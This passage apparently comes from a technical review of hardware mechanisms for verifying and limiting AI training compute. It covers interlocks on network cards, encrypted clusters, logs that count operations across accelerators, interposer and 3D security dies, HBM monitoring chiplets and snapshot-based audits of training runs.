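Petrie and Aarne turn this into 25 requirements. The guarantee processor needs access to data about the workload, an accurate clock and the ability to run general programs. To enforce rules as well as verify them, it also needs some control over the accelerator. It should accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties sign them, such as five of seven states. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones. As a rough guess, they would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% if it had high-level support. They also want it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build before 2030.

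The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than a GPU, which makes it easier to audit. Inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and acting on the majority result, so that a backdoor in one could not falsify a report.

### The interlock

An owner might feed false data to a monitor that sits beside a data path while the real data bypass it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the path itself. All traffic has to go through the interlock, so removing it also cuts the accelerator's connection. The interlock can also work without knowledge of the accelerator's internal design, which makes it easier to adapt to a new GPU whose maker won't share that design.

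An interlock could be a block of circuits on the processor die, a chiplet next to it, part of the HBM, or a separate network component. The closer it is to the processor, the more data it has to handle. On an H100, HBM moves about 3 TB/s, while NVLink carries 900 GB/s between GPUs and the PCIe link toward the wider network carries 128 GB/s. An interlock on the memory path would need about 23 times the capacity of one on the PCIe link, in a part of the package with very little free space. Any delay it added would also slow every access to memory.

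Network cards already have much of the necessary hardware. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption circuits, and it handles 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. Cloud companies also have experience replacing these cards. Amazon puts its own in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and its Nitro cards separate one customer's virtual machine from another's. Custom network hardware could also be an obstacle, since the companies that built it would have to adapt or replace it. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be possible but costly.

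### Forming an encrypted cluster

Large AI jobs run on many GPUs at once, so the guarantee processors have to know which devices are working together. Petrie and Aarne propose that they control this with encryption keys. Each guarantee processor has its own pair of private and public keys, as Nvidia's GPUs do. For bulk data they use AES-GCM, a much faster method in which sender and recipient share one secret key and the recipient can detect any change to a message. They set up a cluster in seven steps:

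1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, with a unique identifier for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a local list or from an outside governance body. The outside body can refuse a connection or limit its duration and bandwidth.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
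5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys sent to it and can check that the senders have approval.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Suppose a regulator has approved a training run on 1,000 GPUs. If the owner connects another hundred, the guarantee processors will not give them session keys, so the added GPUs will be unable to read the traffic. If an outside body takes part in step 3, the protocol also reports the layout of every cluster to that body before work starts.

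Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices. But anyone who breaks into one recipient can read and forge messages from every device that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of their recent traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping. Some network switches do arithmetic on the data that pass through them, so they would need their own guarantee processors and keys.

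### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing this encryption would take if the H100 did it itself. AES with a 256-bit key puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the share of its capacity needed to encrypt a path with bandwidth $B$ is

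$$\frac{75 \times B}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

For the 3 × 10¹² bytes per second of HBM traffic, this gives about 11%. NVLink would take 3% and PCIe 0.5%. (The formula they print for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but their 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.)

The same calculation for Nvidia's Rubin uses the bandwidths given earlier and a rate of about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second, which is implied by Nvidia's training figures.

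| Traffic to encrypt | H100 bandwidth | Share of capacity | Rubin bandwidth | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 8% |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | 0.9 TB/s | 3% | 3 TB/s | 1.3% |
| Toward the wider network | 0.128 TB/s | 0.5% | 0.45 TB/s | 0.2% |

The shares have fallen because computing speed has grown faster than bandwidth, but the amount of work has still risen sharply. Encrypting all of Rubin's memory traffic would take 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, almost three quarters of an H100's capacity.

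These percentages are a rough guide to energy and chip area. The peak rates come from circuits built to multiply matrices, which are poorly suited to the substitutions and bit operations in AES. The Rubin figure also counts floating-point operations, while the H100 figure counts integer ones. In practice, designers would use dedicated encryption circuits, which take no computing time from the GPU and add very little delay. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits that does not depend on the message, so a circuit can prepare the stream in advance and combine it with the data as they arrive. The circuit sends the authentication code separately.

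Encryption at the network card is largely a solved problem, since dedicated circuits in the ConnectX-8 already do it at 100 GB/s. Rubin's memory moves data 192 times as fast, so encrypting that traffic would require adding many encryption circuits to a package that is already crowded and hot.

For cases where even the card's circuits are too slow, Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme that authenticates only a random sample of the data. Sender and recipient share a secret seed that determines which blocks carry a real authentication code, and every other block carries a fake one. An attacker can't tell which codes are real. This avoids most of the computation, but the data are no longer confidential and a few changes may go unnoticed.

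### Counting operations across many accelerators

A limit on training compute is hard to enforce if each GPU reports only its own total. A developer could split one large run into several that look unrelated, or claim that most of a data center is answering users' requests when all of it is training one model. Petrie and Aarne's scheme therefore attaches the count to the data. The count for each result includes all the operations that could have influenced that result, wherever they took place.

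Each interlock keeps a log with one entry per device. At the start, the operator turns each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and the interlock gives it a new session identifier with a count of zero. The count rises as the accelerator works. Whenever the interlock sends data, it puts its whole log in front of them. The receiving interlock adds any devices that are missing from its own log and, for devices in both, keeps the higher count:

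$$L_{\text{new}}(s) = \max\big(L_{\text{own}}(s),\, L_{\text{received}}(s)\big)$$

Here $L(s)$ is the number of operations recorded for device $s$. The compute behind a result is the sum of all entries.

The log's separate entries for each device prevent double counting. Say device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the devices passed on only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, for a false total of 5,000. With the log, A has one entry of 2,000 for itself and one of 1,000 for B, which add up to 3,000.

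Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a log for a million accelerators would be 28 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. A 100 GB/s network card would still take about 0.3 milliseconds to send the log, which would greatly slow a job that exchanges many small messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators.

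Data from outside the cluster are a harder problem. A developer could train a model up to the limit, export it, and bring it back in as supposed training data for a "new" run with a count of zero. One remedy is to log a fingerprint of all outside data and require an auditor to confirm where they came from. Another is to make data wait before they can enter another run. If each run may use 10²⁶ operations and the wait is three months, a developer who wants 10²⁷ needs ten runs and nine waits, which take more than two years. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop developers from secretly combining simultaneous runs, because training requires constant communication.

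Restarting an accelerator clears its working memory but not any disks. If the disks are outside the interlock, the interlock can treat whatever they send as outside data. If they are inside, somebody has to erase them. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 24 hours with the disks and 43 minutes without them.

The interlock also can't compute the local count from network traffic. Petrie and Aarne assume that the count comes from the GPU's performance counters, the code sent to the GPU, or its power use. The scheme protects a count once it is in the log, but a GPU that reports half its operations will lower the total for every result it contributes to.

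### Work that never reaches the card

A single accelerator can compute for days without sending anything over the network, and dozens can work together over a rack's internal switches without using their network cards. At the peak training speed Nvidia gives, the 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack would perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They could reach 10²⁵ operations in three months, but would need two and a half years to reach the 10²⁶ at which the revoked US order required a report. A monitor at the network card is therefore better suited to the very largest training runs than to anything that fits in one rack.

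Petrie and Aarne also describe the rack as having a separate network for storage and the internet, and another for management. The GPUs receive their instructions from the host CPU, not through the card that links them to other racks. An ideal interlock is the only way into the accelerator. A network card comes close to that only if flexHEG's tamper-proof enclosure contains the whole server and every other connection out of the enclosure also has a monitor.

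Counting operations would still be possible if the designers treated each rack as one large accelerator. All the GPUs in a rack would share one total, and any data leaving the rack would carry that total. This would overstate the compute behind some results, because the total would include unrelated jobs run in the same rack.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) weighs the same tradeoff for taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. It judges that tapping a chip's connections to its HBM or to other chips would be very difficult. Taps at the network cards or switches are easier to install but capture less, which may limit their value.

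Network traffic can still reveal whether GPUs are training a model or answering users. Copies of a model that train together have to share their updates to the model's weights after every step, whereas copies that answer users don't need to communicate with each other. For a model with 671 billion parameters, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training requires about 10¹¹ bytes per second between groups of GPUs, and answering users requires about 10⁶.

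Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 KB/s. They then tried DiLoCo, a training method designed to communicate rarely, with the servers synchronising once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronisation still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above their proposed limit of 1 MB/s. A test on four GPUs is weak evidence about a frontier data center, and they warn that better low-communication methods could stay under the limit and that training inside a cluster would avoid it. Their monitor was also ordinary software on the machines it was checking, so an owner could easily falsify its reports. An interlock would make the traffic figures much harder to fake, but it would not help detect training inside the rack.

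### Reading the memory through the card

A network card can use direct memory access (DMA) to read another device's memory without going through the CPU, and Nvidia lets other companies' cards read HBM this way. Petrie and Aarne would use this to check what each GPU is doing. The developer would declare every operation as it happened, for example that the GPU had multiplied two particular blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor would pick some operations at random, read their inputs and results from HBM, and repeat part of the calculation. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, enough to recheck roughly half a percent of the work.

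That can be enough if the choice is random. If a fraction $p$ of the records are false, the chance that $k$ random checks find at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses this formula for a related scheme. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

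The PCIe link limits how much the card can read. The newest version in common use carries 128 GB/s in one direction, so copying Rubin's 288 GB of HBM would take more than two seconds. The GPU could move 43 TB through its memory in that time, so the copy would mix old and new data unless the GPU paused. Reading small samples avoids most of this problem, though the card still has to read them before the GPU overwrites them.

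Verifying that the data are genuine is harder. They leave the HBM through the GPU's memory controller, cross the GPU, and travel over the PCIe link, sometimes through a switch or the CPU. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify these reads. The card might then receive data from a harmless workload while the GPU ran a different one, and the random checks would all succeed. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked such reads by other companies' devices, so a customer who turned it on for privacy would have disabled the check.

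Nvidia's Argus service shows that inspecting memory from a network card is practical. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions*, Argus detects threats in running software by examining small pieces of a machine's memory from a BlueField card, a network card with its own processors. But a guarantee processor has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner, whom Argus protects from intruders.

Timing could make falsification harder. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a test for cases in which neither the GPU nor its host is trustworthy. The GPU computes a fingerprint of some data, and its speed indicates whether the data are in its own fast memory or somewhere slower. A verifier could fill most of the fast memory with random data and use such a test to confirm that the data are stored there, leaving little room for a hidden model. This would work for a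 GPU that is supposed to be idle, but a busy one needs its memory for its declared work, and the test can't show what the GPU does with the data.

DMA therefore closes the gap only if the owner cannot reach the path between the memory and the card. An enclosure around the whole server would protect the cables and switches, and authenticated replies from the GPU would reveal any changes made in transit. The verifier would still have to trust the GPU to report its memory contents accurately, which brings back the dependence on Nvidia that flexHEG was supposed to avoid. A monitor inside the memory stack would read the data before the GPU could change them.

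Power measurements offer an independent check on work inside one accelerator. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a coil that fits around the cable. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work, which was idling and answering requests, and the model raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was training, even when Kimpson used five different methods to disguise the training. But the model needs a complete record of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, it raised an alarm for 99.97% of idle time. A real data center runs a much wider range of permitted work, so false alarms could be a serious problem there. The current also doesn't directly show which AI model is running.

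### New chips or retrofitted ones

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give it better data and make it harder to remove, but it would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne guess that the makers of all leading accelerators would need one to four years to change their designs. They use figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. If they started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

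A new network card avoids both waits, because it needs no change to the GPU and can go into servers already running. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could begin within two to four years if the card proves easy to integrate. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the accelerator designers. Their estimates for the separate research projects total about 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results and the extra work needed for the most sophisticated checks. IFP, an American think tank, published a proposal by one of flexHEG's developers for a three-year programme costing about $30 million. Its goal is a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product. Deployment at scale by 2027 is no longer realistic.

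Engineers have so far built and tested only parts of such a system. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo Design has used programmable network cards to build a bandwidth limiter for a whole tray of GPUs. Of these prototypes, the bandwidth limiter is the closest to an interlock.

Another Amodo Design experiment shows why reprogramming existing cards may not be enough. *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to fingerprint all traffic on a 400-gigabit link so that an auditor could later check the records. A 32-core server managed this for packets of realistic size. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card, which has dedicated encryption circuits, reached only about 162 gigabits per second. The circuits were fast enough, but each packet had to travel from the card's memory to the circuits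 and back. The card can process packets at full speed without this detour, but then it doesn't release the fingerprints. Amodo concludes that some verification plans will need custom or reprogrammable chips, since a full server for each of 10,000 or more links would be impractical. Data centers are meanwhile moving to 800- and 1,600-gigabit links.

Cankaya and colleagues would put the monitor further out, on the cables connecting a data center to the outside world. Passive optical splitters would give both sides a copy of the fingerprints sent to the verifier, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had designed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. However, a monitor there would record nothing of a hidden training run until somebody tried to send the results out.

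*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a high standard for verifying that chips meant to answer users' requests are not secretly training. The author would be confident of slowing training substantially if verifiers could account for more than 95% of all computation, or recompute outputs so precisely that hidden messages could use less than 0.01% of the outputs' capacity. Erasing all memory every few minutes would also be enough, but erasing a GB200 tray takes an estimated 43 minutes even without its disks, which is about ten times too long. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds.

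## Security circuits in the interposer or in a separate die

Circuits inside the package could observe work that a monitor at the network card misses, but if the GPU's designer also makes them, outsiders have to trust that company again. Hardware security researchers have worked on a similar problem since about 2008. They want to use fast commercial processors from factories they don't trust and guard them with security circuits from one they do. Their designs put those circuits either in a die on top of the processor or in the interposer underneath. Almost all of this work concerns CPUs, and it consists of simulations and small prototypes.

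### A security die on top of the processor

The idea began as a way to help programmers find faults in software. A detailed record of what a processor does is useful for this, but few buyers need one, so manufacturers are reluctant to put the circuits for it on every chip. *Introspective 3D Chips* (Mysore, Agrawal and colleagues, 2006) proposed building every processor with connection points for an analysis die and attaching the die only to the units that developers buy. The paper based its estimates on the layout of a Pentium 4. The analysis die would receive 1,024 bits in every clock cycle, or 256 GB/s at 2 GHz, which is twice what an H100's PCIe link carries.

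The connection points would add 0.021 mm² to the processor's area and 0.9% to its power use. The analysis circuits would occupy about 16 mm² and draw 2.7 watts. Putting them on the processor die instead would require long wires across the chip, with about 20,000 amplifying circuits that would draw almost 6 watts. A stack would need only 1,024 amplifying circuits on the processor.

Huffmire, Valamehr and colleagues applied the idea to security in *Trustworthy System Security through 3-D Integrated Hardware* (2008), and later called the added die a "3-D control plane" because it can control the processor as well as observe it. Controlling the processor is difficult because an added die can make new connections but can't cut an existing wire. In *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration* (2010), Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues therefore have the processor's designer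 place tiny switches on selected wires in advance. A resistor holds each switch in its normal position if there is no security die. If there is one, the die can operate the switch through a vertical connection, or post.

Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, in *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration*, count the posts that each operation needs:

| Operation | Effect | Posts per signal |
|---|---|---|
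| Tapping | Copies a signal to the security die | 2 |
| Disabling | Stops a signal | 1 |
| Rerouting | Sends a signal to the security die instead of its destination | 3 |
| Inserting | Sends a signal from the security die into the processor | 2 |
| Overriding | Stops a signal and replaces it with another | 3 |

A usage meter would need only tapping. A licensing scheme that halts the chip would also need disabling or overriding.

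Valamehr and colleagues worked out one example in detail, a monitor for the processor's cache. The cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When two programs share a cache, one can learn about the other by checking which of its own data the other has pushed out. Attackers have recovered encryption keys this way. The monitor records which program owns each protected part of the cache. If another program is about to push out protected data, the security die overrides the signal that would allow it.

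When compiled for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, the monitor needed 291 logic blocks, compared with 468 for the simple cache it guarded. The cache's top speed stayed at 151 MHz. In a separate simulation, reserving a quarter of a cache for one program slowed standard test programs by an average of 0.2%. On a small ARM processor, the monitor would need fewer than 100 posts.

The speed result is less reassuring at higher clock speeds. A signal can take up to 0.29 nanoseconds to cross between the dies and reach the far corner. That delay is negligible at 151 MHz, where a clock cycle lasts 6.6 nanoseconds, but at 2 GHz it could take up more than half of the half-nanosecond cycle. This matters for a monitor that has to approve each action before it happens, but not for a meter, whose counts can arrive a few cycles late.

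*A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues, 2013) describes a general-purpose socket that supports all of these operations, so that one processor could work with different security dies. The researchers estimated that 128 sockets would add about 4.5% to the area of a very simple processor, and a much smaller share to a large one. They ran small prototypes on FPGA boards and left building an actual stack to future work. Connection density would no longer be an obstacle, because 1,024 posts would fit in less than 0.04 mm² at TSMC's 6-micrometre pitch.

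### What the security die still depends on

A security die from a trusted factory can still fail if it depends on the processor for something essential. Huffmire and colleagues list power, communication, timing and heat as such dependencies. If the processor controlled the security die's power supply, it could switch the die off and keep working. If the die's messages went out through the processor, hostile circuits in the processor could read, change or withhold them. Huffmire and colleagues recommend giving the security die its own power and its own route out of the package, such as dedicated pins or a short-range radio link. Even the slowest of these routes could carry a usage report of 256 bytes a minute.

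Heat is a smaller worry for compute governance. A processor running harder than planned could overheat the whole stack and force it to shut down, but then the owner couldn't use the processor either.

Hidden circuits in the processor are harder to deal with. Huffmire and colleagues assume that the processor may contain design mistakes and run hostile software, but that nobody has deliberately altered its hardware. Without that assumption, they write, nobody can be sure that a post carries the intended signal. A dishonest GPU maker could connect the meter's posts to a circuit that produces plausible numbers, and the security die would sign them.

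The switches also have the wrong default for compute governance. Valamehr and colleagues designed the processor to work normally without a security die, because most customers would buy it that way. An owner who wants to avoid monitoring would want to do the same. An AI accelerator would instead need essential signals to stay off until the security die turns them on. Every accelerator would then need the extra die, so the original economic argument, that only a few customers pay for it, would no longer apply.

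### An interposer that checks every request

Putting the security circuits in the interposer, underneath the chiplets, solves part of this problem, because the chiplets need the interposer to reach one another and their shared memory. Removing the interposer would cut those connections, so it acts as an interlock. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea, and *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) describes it in more detail.

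Their design requires an active interposer, which contains transistors, rather than a passive one, which has only wires. The chiplets may come from anyone, and the researchers assume that some contain hostile circuits or run hostile software. The interposer contains the communication network, a small trusted processor that sets the rules, and a monitor in front of each block of shared memory.

When a chiplet requests data from memory, the interposer labels the request with the number of the port it came through, so a chiplet can't send requests under another chiplet's identity. The monitor then looks for a policy that allows the request. Each policy states which core it applies to, which range of addresses that core may use, and whether the core may read, write or both. If no policy allows the request, the monitor drops it before it reaches the memory, returns a generic error message and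 alerts the trusted processor. A refusal takes as long as an approval, so an attacker can't use the delay to find out which addresses hold protected data.

The monitor can also block particular values, so it could stop a core from copying a secret key into shared memory. Checking values adds one clock cycle to the requests it applies to, because the monitor has to wait for the data to arrive. Checking the address adds no cycles.

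Nabeel and colleagues simulated a system with four chiplets of 16 cores each. The cores were Cortex-M0s, tiny processors of the kind found in household devices. They also produced a layout with commercial design tools but did not manufacture the system.

This design does not address information leaks through cache coherence messages, which the cores of larger processors exchange to keep their private cached copies of shared data consistent. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which a program on one chiplet writes to chosen addresses, and the system announces each write to every chiplet. A hostile circuit on another chiplet reads the pattern of addresses as ones and zeros. In simulation, the attack transmitted 4.22 megabits per second without breaking any memory access rule, so the earlier monitors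 would not have blocked it.

Their remedy is to check coherence messages as well. Every message that enters the interposer passes through a checker, which looks up the sender's permissions in a table. More checkers at the memory controllers stop announcements from reaching chiplets that have no access to the relevant memory. For each chiplet and region of memory, the table uses two bits to record whether the chiplet has no access, can only read, or can read and write. With eight chiplets and the 32 to 64 regions they consider sufficient, the table would take up only 64 to 128 bytes. If a chiplet breaks the rules, the whole system stops, because isolating a single chiplet safely would require changes to the coherence system.

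Chacon and colleagues simulated 64 full CPU cores in eight chiplets and found that the checks slowed the system by about 4%. This is an average over standard CPU programs, according to *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a review by several of the same researchers. Programs that rarely go beyond their caches barely slow down, while those that exchange a lot of data slow down more.

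The review also reports that a secured system with an active interposer uses 3.2% less power and 18.5% less silicon area than an unsecured one with a passive interposer. The area saving comes from moving the communication network and voltage regulators out of the chiplets and into the interposer, which a designer could do without adding any monitors. Comparing two active interposers, one with monitors and one without, would better measure how much power and area the security circuits add.

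### A monitor from a different factory

For compute governance, the main advantage of both approaches is that the monitor and the processor can come from different factories. A country that distrusts the few makers of leading AI processors can't easily build its own advanced factory, but a monitor is much easier to manufacture. Williams and colleagues expect active interposers to use 65- or 90-nanometre processes, which date from the 2000s, and consider it realistic for a trusted domestic factory to make them. The larger features these processes produce should also help inspectors compare a sample with the published design.

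Two rival states could therefore agree on a monitor from a factory that both can inspect, even if only one of them has access to the factory that makes the GPUs. They would still have to trust the interposer's maker, because an interposer carries all the traffic between chiplets and a hostile maker could spy on every customer. Nabeel and colleagues also require trusted assembly, since someone could otherwise swap the parts before joining them. Inspectors would have to watch the packaging plant or take apart a random sample of finished accelerators.

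A bigger problem is that Nabeel and colleagues exclude physical attacks by the owner, who is the main suspect in compute governance. They had in mind a government agency that buys chiplets it doesn't trust and runs them in a secure building. A trusted factory protects the monitor only until the accelerator leaves the packaging plant, so another mechanism has to show whether the owner has opened the package afterward.

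### From CPU chiplets to an AI accelerator

Many interposers in use today are passive, and adding transistors would turn a layer of wiring into a very large chip in which a manufacturing defect could break the circuits. Williams and colleagues reduce this risk by filling only 2.68% of the interposer with circuits, so most defects would fall where they do no harm. The monitor could instead go in a separate security chiplet on a passive interposer. Nabeel and colleagues object that this would create a bottleneck if all traffic had to pass through the chiplet, and that a hostile chiplet could bypass the monitor if it did not.

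GPUs can hide short delays by switching to other work while they wait for data, so a few extra cycles might slow them less than they would slow a CPU. The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. The widest links that Chacon and colleagues simulated carry 128 bits per cycle at 1 GHz, or 16 GB/s, and Rubin's memory traffic would fill 1,200 of them. The monitors would have to keep up with that traffic using transistors about twenty years behind those in the GPU.

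The position of the memory controller adds to the difficulty. In the simulated systems, chiplets send requests across a network in the interposer, and a checker can read the address at the front of each request. In an accelerator, the memory controllers are usually on the processor side, and the interposer carries the raw electrical signals between them and the HBM. Rubin's eight stacks have 16,384 data lines, each running at more than 9 gigabits per second. To intercept this traffic, the interposer would have to receive and retransmit the signal on every line. Monitoring only the command lines would be easier and might be enough to count reads and writes, but the monitor could not block anything.

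Chacon and colleagues write that their scheme would also work for GPUs that are cache-coherent and follow the usual shared-memory rules, but they did not simulate one. Even if it worked, the interposer could monitor only traffic between dies. It could count bytes but not arithmetic operations, and a processor with a large cache can do a lot of arithmetic on each byte it fetches. A security die on top could tap the operation counters directly, but only if the GPU's designer had provided the posts and connected them honestly.

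The two fabric and cache dies in AMD's MI455X are already close to an active interposer, and a checker there could observe requests before they become raw memory signals. But AMD would have to build the checker in, because an old factory could not make a practical substitute for such fast dies. The checker would therefore not be independent of the GPU's designer.

### Proving which dies are in the package

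Once a package contains dies from several companies, a verifier needs to know that each one is genuine. Standards bodies have developed most of the building blocks for this. The Trusted Computing Group's DICE standard describes how even a simple device can derive an identity from a secret in its hardware and a fingerprint of its firmware:

$$k = F\big(s,\, H(\text{firmware})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the hardware secret, $H$ is a hash function, and $F$ is a function that nobody can feasibly run backward to find $s$. The device uses $k$ to generate its signing keys. If someone changes the firmware, $k$ changes, and the device can no longer sign under its old identity.

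SPDM, a protocol from the industry body DMTF, standardises how one component challenges another and receives a signed reply, much as a verifier does with an H100. Within a package, a lead root of trust could challenge every chiplet, combine the replies into a list and sign it. An outside verifier would then need only this one report, which would change if a chiplet were replaced.

Since its 2024 version, UCIe, the main open standard for links between chiplets, has also defined a common way to send management messages inside a package. The interposer research does not yet address this. Williams and colleagues leave both UCIe and secure boot to future work.

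Like attestation on Nvidia's GPUs, these checks can't reveal a hidden circuit, so Williams and colleagues do not consider a security chiplet sufficient by itself. An untrusted factory could tamper with that chiplet too, and the chiplet can check only what the network between the chiplets delivers to it.

A monitor's signature also has to identify the monitored processor. Otherwise, an owner could forward a verifier's challenge to a genuine monitor in another package. The packaging plant could prevent this by giving the monitor and the processor a shared secret when it joins them, and each could then be set to work only with the other. A passive interposer has no transistors, so it can't hold a key or sign a message, and only a physical inspection could show that someone had replaced it.

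## A monitoring chiplet beneath the memory stack

*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, ICML Workshop on Technical AI Governance, 2025) proposes placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" under each HBM stack, where it would observe everything the processor reads from the stack or writes to it. A network card receives almost none of this traffic, and an interposer made in an old factory would struggle to keep up with it. The chiplet is meant to certify what an accelerator has done without requiring trust in any other component, including the processor.

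HBM follows an industry standard, so one chiplet design could work with accelerators from several companies. Petrie and Aarne add that HBM is hard to manufacture and that all leading accelerators depend on it, so an owner could not easily do without it. A chiplet under a stack would also be hard to reach with tools. Still, in their research plan they leave open whether a guarantee processor in the HBM would be much harder to defeat than one on the network card.

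Some of the parts for this chiplet already exist. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source roots of trust. The chiplet would also need non-volatile storage for its records, because DRAM loses its contents without power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that ordinary flash memory might be enough if it has a protective enclosure and a filtered power supply.

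The chiplet could gather evidence in three ways. It could take snapshots of the memory stack, log GPU instructions to show what work changed the stack's contents, and repeat a random sample of the calculations and data transfers that the developer claims to have carried out.

### Auditing a training run from snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how snapshots could reveal the history of a training run. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so developers split the weights and place one part, or shard, on each. Training updates the shards after every step, so each accelerator's memory always contains a recent result of the run. The audit has five steps:

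1. At a random moment, firmware on the accelerator briefly pauses the work and computes a hash of the shard.
2. The firmware stores the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps a full copy of the shard.
3. The developer also keeps a training transcript. It consists of the settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and regular checkpoints of the whole model.
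4. Inspectors later read the hashes from a sample of accelerators. For each one, the developer supplies the matching shard and the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them.

The repeated training must end close to the developer's own checkpoint:

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here $W_{i+k}$ is the developer's checkpoint, and $W'_{i+k}$ is what the verifier gets after repeating $k$ steps from the previous checkpoint. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights, and $\varepsilon$ allows for small rounding differences. If a run has 1,000 such segments, repeating ten of them takes 1% of the original computation. The verifier would do this on a "trusted cluster", a set of disconnected machines that both sides trust, so the developer would not have to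 hand over any secrets.

The hash stops the developer from substituting a different shard later. Because the timing is random, the developer also can't predict the next snapshot and load innocuous weights just before it.

A developer could still invent a false history for a genuine shard. Most crudely, it could claim that the shard was the random starting point of a new run. To prevent this, Shavit would require all starting weights to come from a public random number generator with a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them. The developer could also be required to commit to the data and settings before training begins. Nobody knows then when a snapshot will happen or what the weights will be, so the developer can't prepare a false transcript that ends at the right values. It is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning that generates its data during training. Nobody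 had proved such a protocol secure when Shavit wrote, and researchers had already found ways to fool the original checkpoint test.

The number of accelerators to inspect depends on the chance $q$ that a randomly chosen one contains a relevant snapshot:

$$q = \frac{n}{C}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)$$

In this formula, $n$ of the developer's $C$ accelerators take part in the run, each takes $f$ snapshots a day on average, and inspectors look at the last $T$ days. Shavit's examples assume one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month. For a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, spread over a year and hidden among 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, they would need to examine only 60, because a larger run has to use more of the chips.

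More frequent snapshots would hardly help, since even constant ones would lower the first figure only from 771 to about 730. The chiplet's main advantage would be its independence from the accelerator's maker. In Shavit's design the maker writes the firmware, so a verifier may suspect that the maker and the developer have agreed to leave a way around it.

Firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different places. A chiplet could avoid this by hashing the whole stack. Alternatively, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that when loading a job, the developer could declare whether it is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights and data.

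### How long a snapshot takes

Micron's 36 GB stack moves about 2.8 TB/s, so reading all of it takes

$$\frac{36 \times 10^{9}}{2.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.013 \text{ seconds}$$

or 13 milliseconds. A GPU's stacks can all be read at once, so a full GPU takes no longer than one stack.

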